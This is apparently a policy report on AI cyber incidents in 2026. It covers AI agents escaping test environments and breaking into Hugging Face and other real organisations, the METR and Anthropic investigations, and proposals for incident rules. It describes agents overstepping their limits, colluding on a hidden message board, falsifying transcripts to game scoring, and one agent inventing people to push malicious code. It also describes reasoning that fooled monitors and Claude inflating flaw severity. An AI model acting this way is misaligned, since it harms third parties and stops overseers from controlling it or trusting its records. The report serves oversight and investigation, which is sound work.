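The lack of defenders may matter more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found a sharp rise in that model's hacking ability but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its evasion score, which roughly measures the ability to avoid detection, barely improved, from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52%. A company with a good security team watching its network may therefore be safer than the Zero Energy results suggest, though many companies have no such team.

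The NCSC still treated the result as urgent. In its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". The network took five months to build and lasted four days against GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November. Researchers can still use it to compare models' speed and cost, but they can no longer use success rates to rank models that always succeed.

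An institute that waits for a jump before building its next test will therefore publish its results months late. It needs a stock of finished tests that no current model can pass, and it should start building a replacement as soon as a model makes real progress on one. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) listed harder hacking tests among the world's AI safety research priorities. Adding active defenders to the tests would be a good start, since AISI proposed this in April and Irregular's evasion scores suggest it would make the tests difficult for the models.

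### More reports than maintainers could handle

The same models that break into networks can find flaws for defenders to fix, but each fix takes several steps. Anthropic's models first list possible flaws in open-source software. Staff at one of six outside security firms try to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. The software's maintainers then have to write and release a fix, and users have to install it.

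The first step soon moved faster than the others. Anthropic reported on 22 May, 45 days after the launch, that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. In a separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. People had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 91% were real and 62% were real and serious.

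Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to slow down. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to repair.

The May totals below come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted in a message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). The November totals come directly from the dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November. Both sets of totals cover open-source flaws of every severity, and the November totals include findings by other Claude models.

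| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and learned of about three repairs a day. At that repair rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports.

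In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs. Researchers customarily allow 90 days before publishing a flaw, and it was still early in that period. Anthropic was also probably missing some repairs that maintainers had made without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applied by November. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports still had no known repair more than five months later. Some of these may be missed repairs or false alarms, but overload seems to be the main explanation.

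A backlog also built up before flaws reached maintainers. By November the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws had reached maintainers. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 reports directly, without the same check, partly because some had asked for them that way. Anthropic says it considers how many reports a project is already receiving.

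Delays in reporting also create extra work. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's records about five months into the project and found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Claude also tended to exaggerate how serious flaws were. Among the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Exaggerated ratings make it harder for volunteers with little time to decide which flaws to repair first.

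Organisations with paid staff coped much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in code they controlled. Some large open-source projects also kept up. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project repaired more than a thousand flaws in October.

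Anthropic's $4 million in donations now looks small beside its $100 million in credits. Credits can help a maintainer draft a repair, but somebody who knows the code still has to check that the repair works and breaks nothing else. A future programme of this kind should probably pay for maintainers' time before sending reports, and send each project only as many reports as it can handle.

### Banks and governments

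Banks are exposed to the backlog because they depend heavily on software they do not write. One partner bank in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Banks outside the programme could mainly install patches faster and hope their suppliers did the same.

In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) said AI could transform hacking and defence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, and China's top intelligence official had voiced similar concerns. Such warnings can persuade managers to spend money on security, but a bank can't use them to decide which of its programs to repair first. Anthropic, its partners and the affected maintainers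 were the organisations that knew about specific unrepaired flaws.

### Time for defenders and claims few could check

Simon Willison, a software developer, supported the restriction on the day of the launch. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), he thought it credible that the software industry needed time to prepare. The case for restricting a model that can write working attacks is strong. Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards good enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and a general release would have given attackers access at the same time as defenders.

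The head start was fairly short, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones by 30 April. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, and three days later the US government forced its temporary withdrawal. By 23 July, 107 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was weaker on average, had completed The Last Ones once. AISI had cautioned that the usual delay between closed and open models might not predict how soon open models would catch up this time.

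In early November, British officials had still not seen a rise in attacks to match the number of flaws that developers were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap open models, among other tools, and exploited known flaws that their victims had not fixed. Glasswing did little to prevent such attacks because it concentrated on finding unknown flaws.

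Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) disputes that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details and asking people to trust it. The security company VulnCheck noted that Anthropic claimed thousands of serious flaws in its launch research but named only one with an entry in the standard public catalogue. Later records did not settle the matter, because VulnCheck's Garrity counted 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's detailed list while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

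Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws. As a partial substitute, it published a hash for each flaw, a short code computed from the full description. Once the description is public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic has not changed the description since publishing the hash. This technique is useful for any finding too dangerous to publish immediately. But a hash does not show that the flaw is real or serious, and the date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders cannot confirm when it found the flaw.

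AISI's tests filled part of the gap by independently showing that the model could carry out a long attack. AISI did not check Anthropic's count of flaws or whether an older model could have found the same ones. The security firms checked individual flaws, but Anthropic had engaged them and they saw only what its models had found.

A fairly small experiment could have answered the question about older models. Anthropic could have given two or three independent teams access to Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, had them run both models on the same unexamined code with the same budget, and let them publish how many real flaws each model found. The teams could have reported those totals without describing any unrepaired flaws.

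## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: an outside investigation in six days

Three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI had to decide how much outsiders could see of a serious incident. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, many of the AI agents taking the test escaped their closed environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and data. They accessed internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

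OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done and why. The researchers spent six days in its offices and published their report 46 days after the break-in began. They had better evidence than most outsiders get after an AI incident, but OpenAI chose the questions they studied.

### The victim noticed first

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

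| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unexpected activity by agents taking the test; they let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service and shuts the service down | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 4 before |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
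| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 |
| 28 July | METR publishes a framework for investigating such incidents | 17 |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account; METR and OpenAI agree on an outside inquiry | 18 |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports | 46 |

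Hugging Face had stopped the attack, told the public and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that OpenAI took a week or more from the first misbehaviour to find out. According to dates OpenAI gave later, it took 12 days from 8 July, when the activity that led to the attack began.

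The two companies discussed the attack without realising this. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about OpenAI's own systems started a separate investigation, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and reported that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation.

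OpenAI had missed earlier chances to respond. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Even after the shutdown of 5 July, the incident-response managers did not realise how much the agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

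So noticing was the slowest step. Once OpenAI's staff were investigating the alert of 19 July, they took about a day to make the connection and about another day to tell the public.

Hugging Face also produced the first detailed account that other security teams could check. It included lines of code and evidence from the company's systems, while OpenAI's report four weeks later contained no code (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. But it could see only what the attackers had done on its own machines, and OpenAI held the transcripts that contained the agents' reasoning.

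### Two planned days, then four more

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders read some of those transcripts. The outsiders were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Greenblatt worked on a contract with METR. All three started that evening and planned to finish on 31 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation and the work itself in unusual detail. As usual, METR took no payment but used the developer's models for free, in this case about $400,000 worth.

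The researchers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and got another 200, along with the full contents of the main message board, which arrived late on the final day. On 1 August they told OpenAI in a draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts or what was missing.

OpenAI invited the researchers back for 5 and 6 August, and they used the visit to measure how much activity was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

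For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. A simple search had identified every agent in the test that appeared to have used the main message board during the week of the attack. The researchers now had about 1,300 transcripts. They sampled another 100 messages and this time found the likely author of 99, so they could probably do the same for at least 95% of all messages on the board. Because some transcripts had gaps, METR estimates that the full set covered a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

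Other investigators should copy this check because it takes little effort and, in this case, provided a number in place of a developer's assurance. It requires a second record to compare with the transcripts, and here both records came from OpenAI. The researchers looked for signs that agents had deleted or changed messages and found attempts but no successes.

The extra visits improved the findings but delayed them. If the team had published its draft of 1 August, the public would have had an outside account 11 days after OpenAI's disclosure. That account would have used less than a third of the evidence and missed the falsified records the team found on its third visit. On 3 August METR offered to go ahead with the data it had, provided it could describe the limits clearly. OpenAI accepted, but the team's later tests and OpenAI's offer of more data superseded that plan.

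OpenAI presented its own account of the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August, the day the researchers returned to OpenAI's offices. The public learned many of the main facts from the company three weeks before any outsider could comment on them, and the agreement did not let METR check the talk. A two-page statement from METR in early August would have been useful. METR could have given a provisional count of the agents and described how much evidence was missing, then published the full report later in the month.

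### What the researchers found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using the main message board. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

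METR also found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's automated scoring worked. They had already figured out how to produce correct answers, but feared the scoring would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They had read about such a check in the paper describing the test, though OpenAI's version of the test apparently did not include it. This finding corrected the usual explanation of the attack, reported by The Decoder and others in July, that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

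This matters for prevention because a company that thought its agents were after the answers might just hide the answers better. The researchers' account points to the tasks themselves as the cause. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack in the way the instructions require. An agent given an impossible task has reason to look for another way to pass. OpenAI's analysis supports this. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%.

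Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway, partly to help the other agents. One agent vetoed another's plan to email a real person, and the other dropped it. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

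Agents deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The examples the team found were small and obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scoring, not people. METR could not rule out subtler cases. Future investigators will need at least one record that the agents cannot alter, since an altered transcript could mislead everyone who reads it.

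### Three people and over a thousand pages

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The researchers could not read them all in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and the researchers read some of the passages the agents flagged. The whole effort cost about $300 per transcript at OpenAI's prices.

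OpenAI's help made this possible. It raised the team's limit on model use from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. It also switched off safeguards against hacking, which had interfered with the work because the transcripts were full of hacking. An investigator with an ordinary customer account would probably have faced both obstacles.

The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could absorb. The researchers had no time to read much of the output from three of the 12 searches, including one on how agents evaded security checks. The investigation therefore lacked people more than computing power. Hiring three more analysts for two weeks would have cost much less than running the models did, assuming METR could have found them.

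Relying on AI also introduced errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the falsified entries. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, the model failed to make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials for a plainly malicious and deceptive act.

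GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying but say they might not have noticed if it had lied. Critics object that this method would fail completely if models were covering for one another, which is one of the things investigators need to find out.

That objection is right, though METR could not have studied so much material in the time without AI. It would be sensible to have an unrelated model repeat the most important searches on a sample of transcripts, and to have people read the cases where the two models disagree. OpenAI would understandably hesitate to send its transcripts to a competitor's servers, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

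### Was the inquiry independent?

The agreement covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

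OpenAI requested the last question and set the period, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so only about one week of that period could be studied in detail.

Those terms excluded much of what the public would want to know. The team could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) lists other exclusions, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

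The dates also excluded some serious events. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of part of its research computing. OpenAI's report describes these events and the alerts the company had missed. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

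The outside researchers could not run the main model either. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the outside researchers from testing whether the model would behave the same way again. OpenAI kept copies in restricted storage, so it could still allow such tests on isolated machines.

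OpenAI could also remove any information from the text that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version, and removed details of how the main model was trained and used. METR made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on structure, emphasis and tone. METR says it points out every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

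METR worried that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Critics argue that nobody in another industry would call this an independent investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, the questions and the initial evidence, could edit the result, and will decide whether to invite METR next time. It also gets credit for openness without having outsiders examine its conduct. Some of these critics praise the researchers' work but object to its terms. They want a law requiring companies to accept investigators after a sufficiently serious incident.

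On the other hand, OpenAI took part in the inquiry voluntarily. It twice invited the researchers back when they found the evidence inadequate, and nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions during a busy period. Greenblatt calls the result "an excellent precedent". OpenAI also handed over the larger set of transcripts without knowing everything the team would find in it, and let METR publish the discovery of falsified entries.

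Both sides are partly right. The findings on what the agents did that week are credible, because the team measured how complete its evidence was and described its weaknesses at length. But nobody independent has investigated how OpenAI handled the incident, including why it resumed testing on 7 July. Calling the inquiry independent without mentioning its scope could easily lead readers to think it covered OpenAI's handling too.

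Cotra took a graver view of the incident than the joint report's careful tone suggests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

### How air-accident investigators work

Critics of the inquiry often compare it with plane crash investigations. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates these crashes. It keeps investigators on call and can send a team within hours of a major accident. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days, which sets out the facts established so far and usually does not give a cause. The final report often takes a year or more.

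Throughout an investigation, the NTSB has the legal power to demand documents and testimony and to inspect and test the aircraft. The airline and the manufacturer normally take part because they know the aircraft best, but the NTSB directs the work and writes the report.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off. NTSB investigators reached the scene the next day. In a preliminary report published 32 days after the accident, they concluded that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing. The NTSB did not determine a probable cause until June 2025, more than 17 months after the accident.

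METR's report appeared 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, about as fast as a preliminary air-accident report. The important difference was that METR lacked the NTSB's powers. The NTSB did not need Boeing's permission to ask how the company had let the bolts go missing, and Boeing could not limit the inquiry to a particular week.

Even with legal powers, though, investigators may not get the evidence they need. Two months after the Alaska Airlines accident, the NTSB's chair complained to Congress that Boeing had still not named some of the workers the board wanted to interview. The aircraft's cockpit voice recording was also lost because the recorder had recorded over it. An investigator of AI incidents with similar powers would also need rules on keeping evidence, since a subpoena cannot recover deleted transcripts.

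The comparison with airline accidents also has limits. Serious airline accidents are rare, but The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. No agency could send a full team to every such case, so a law would have to define which ones were serious enough. An account of an AI incident detailed enough for others to check could also contain usable methods of attack, whereas a published photograph of a broken aircraft part is less likely to help someone repeat the accident.

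### Quick facts first, causes later

Air-accident investigators separate early facts from later conclusions about the cause. METR proposed something similar on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It wanted developers to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

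The Decoder explains that METR's framework has two parts. In one, investigators would establish what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, and whether they deceived people or worked together. In the other, they would look for the root cause by asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would fix the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

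The August inquiry answered most of the first part for one week of activity, and almost none of the second part. Its access had similar limits.

| Access METR proposed | Access in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity in one week |
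| Interview staff | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Search training data for earlier incidents of the same kind | Outside the agreed questions |
| Retrain models without parts of the training data, for the most thorough inquiries | Outside the agreed questions |

In its own root-cause work, OpenAI reviewed millions of records from past training and testing. It attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It also created a test that measures how often a model attacks the systems around it. OpenAI reports that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses.

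An outside root-cause inquiry should examine those claims in particular. The hundredfold reduction is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but the agents in July ran without that protection, as models in internal tests often do. The explanation also does not account for why training produced models that would attack another company to pass a test. Impossible tasks are common in software testing, and a person who gets one will usually report it.

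METR's split between a quick inquiry into the basic facts and a slower one into root causes would work better if each part had a deadline. Investigators could publish the basic facts within two weeks of gaining access, with an estimate of how much evidence they had seen, then begin the root-cause inquiry under an agreement signed before the incident. Without such an agreement, a developer can allow the quick inquiry, accept praise for it and never get round to the slower one. By early December 2026, more than three months after the August reports, nobody had published a follow-up to METR's inquiry on how training had produced the behaviour.

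### California, the EU and proposals for new rules

Public authorities played little part in this. California's reporting law, meant for the most dangerous AI incidents, had been in force for six months when hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from an AI governance research organisation, reports that state officials found the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

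OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. On 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. A formal investigation could lead to penalties and establish legal responsibility, but it would start too late to help other developers fix the same weaknesses quickly.

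GovAI makes seven recommendations. Governments should:

1. require developers to report near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
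7. make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The first two could have made a difference before the break-in. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service. If a rule had required developers to report near misses in internal testing within 72 hours, OpenAI's report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. An agency could not have investigated properly in those three days, but it could have asked why OpenAI had already resumed testing. Having to write the report might also have led OpenAI's managers to look at the message board sooner.

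A way to trace the agents would have helped once the attack began. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. If the agents' traffic had carried a reliable label and Hugging Face had known whom to call, OpenAI could have stopped them days earlier. A label is less useful against agents that try to remove it or send their traffic through other people's machines, so the developer would also need its own records.

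The recommendation on preserving data addresses a problem METR ran into repeatedly. OpenAI's transcripts did not show when an agent took each action, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times from clues such as clock readings. Many transcripts were also incomplete. Rules requiring timestamps and complete copies stored out of the agents' reach would have saved the team some of its six days.

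Legal protection for early reports is harder to design. US law offers a partial model. It keeps the NTSB's own accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Protection for AI developers should similarly cover what they tell investigators without excusing the underlying negligence. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility for a preventable attack by reporting it promptly.

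Of the seven proposals, compulsory independent investigation would change the most, because it would let investigators pursue questions that OpenAI excluded in August. GovAI would reserve it for sufficiently serious cases, and the attack on Hugging Face should surely qualify. The main obstacle is staffing, since METR struggled to read its own results with three people and few other organisations could have supplied a team.

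*Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, addresses the US government in particular. It argues that the incident exposed deep flaws in leading AI companies' security practices and in how governments oversee those companies. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Out of Bounds*, a summary from a Mexican university, concludes that the government should set enforceable standards for containing agents, make companies report breaches during testing, and strengthen requirements for evaluating models.

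Containment standards would complement GovAI's proposals, most of which apply after something has gone wrong. But the standards would need updating as models become more capable. In July, OpenAI believed its test environment was secure, and the environment might well have met a standard based on common practice at the time.

The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 adopted some of these ideas, including reports of near misses during training and testing, but required neither those reports nor an outside investigation. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after their agents broke out. Anthropic made those decisions itself when it searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure.

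## Anthropic's search of its own records: a fast answer and its correction

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 gave every other developer a reason to check its own tests. Anthropic began looking two days later, and on 30 July it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Nine days was very fast for a company that had not known about the problem. But Anthropic had missed a fourth case, and in September it also withdrew part of its explanation of the first three.

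### Three cases in 141,006 runs

Anthropic wanted to know whether any model had reached the internet during a hacking test that should have been sealed off. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests that day after finding signs that Claude might have got online. By the next day they had identified three cases among 141,006 runs. They began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published their account on 30 July.

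In each test, Claude had to break into a simulated network built by the security firm Irregular and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it with access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs it took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
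- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in the Python language. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test.

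The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, yet neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third. PyPI's automatic checks had removed the malicious package, apparently without anyone tracing it to an AI test. Hugging Face had caught its intruders before OpenAI knew they were its own agents, but the victims in Anthropic's case had no reason to investigate. Developers have to search their own records because those records may hold the only evidence of an incident.

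Dividing three by 141,006 does not give the chance that a Claude model will attack a real system. As a commentary on btw.media points out, the runs differed in model, set-up and opportunity to get online, and four of the six affected runs hit the same organisation.

### What the quick search missed

Anthropic had been discussing an outside review with METR. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. These runs included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026.

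Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, attributes the gap to the number of transcripts and the wish to disclose quickly. The July search was "agentic", which generally means that an AI agent chooses where to look as it searches. An agent can search many records this way, but it can easily miss a whole group of them unless somebody gives it a complete list to work through. Anthropic found the gap because it had to assemble the records for outside reviewers, so the review was useful before it had properly begun.

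The July report had dated the earliest cases to April, but the newly found case happened at least two months earlier. Anthropic had released the finished Opus 4.6 on 5 February, apparently without knowing that an early version had just broken into real systems.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

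Two experiments supported the new view. In the first, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the PyPI run separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in its reasoning only about 1% of the time.

In the other experiment, Anthropic restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test in about 45% of replays, much the same as before. It gave up its original route only when a line stated outright that the machine was on the public internet.

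The research model also looked worse on a second examination. In July Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that this model stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model usually carried on attacking, so the stop may have been luck. The September report also says that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July report did not mention.

Nobody could reasonably have expected all these experiments within nine days. But on 30 July Anthropic could have published what the models did and left open why they did it. That would have been just as fast and needed much less correction.

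### A filter for 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, transcripts of many tests unrelated to hacking, and training records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity.

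The first scan passed 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, on to the next stage. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review those 9.2 million, so Anthropic had little choice but to use a model.

Claude never reviewed the 471.8 million transcripts that the first scan did not select. Any of them could contain a missed case, for example if a model reached the internet through a relay and no public address appeared in the record. If Claude wrongly judged a case harmless, the transcript would still be among the 9.2 million it reviewed, and a better reviewer could find it later. Neither stage could find a case in a record that Anthropic had not kept or had left out of the search.

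Claude could miss an attack if the reasoning in the record makes it look harmless. Anthropic found in testing that new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. The September search did catch that attack, but a similar case with more convincing reasoning might be missed. One remedy would be to have Claude reread a sample of the records with the reasoning removed, leaving only the actions and their results.

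Finding all four known cases again is encouraging but weak evidence. A search that caught only half of such cases would still find all four one time in 16. Random checks of the discarded transcripts would not help much, because the cases are rare. If auditors read 100,000 of them and found nothing, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000, which would mean some 14,000 missed cases.

Comparing the transcripts with a separate record, as METR did with the message board at OpenAI, would be more useful. Network logs would be the obvious choice, if Anthropic and its partners kept them. An auditor could list every connection from a test machine to the outside world and check whether the search had flagged the matching transcript.

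### AISI's alarm on 28 July

Britain's AISI discovered an incident in its own testing the day after Anthropic notified the affected organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team saw data leaving a test machine on 28 July through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, and published its findings on 4 August.

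AISI had run a hacking test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented people to press for its approval. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

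AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and it concedes it did not reconsider this choice quickly enough as models improved. The agents acted between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's disclosure and after Anthropic had suspended its hacking tests. By 24 July Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Developers should have a standing rule to give same-day warning of such a discovery to everyone testing the model, even if the public account takes another week.

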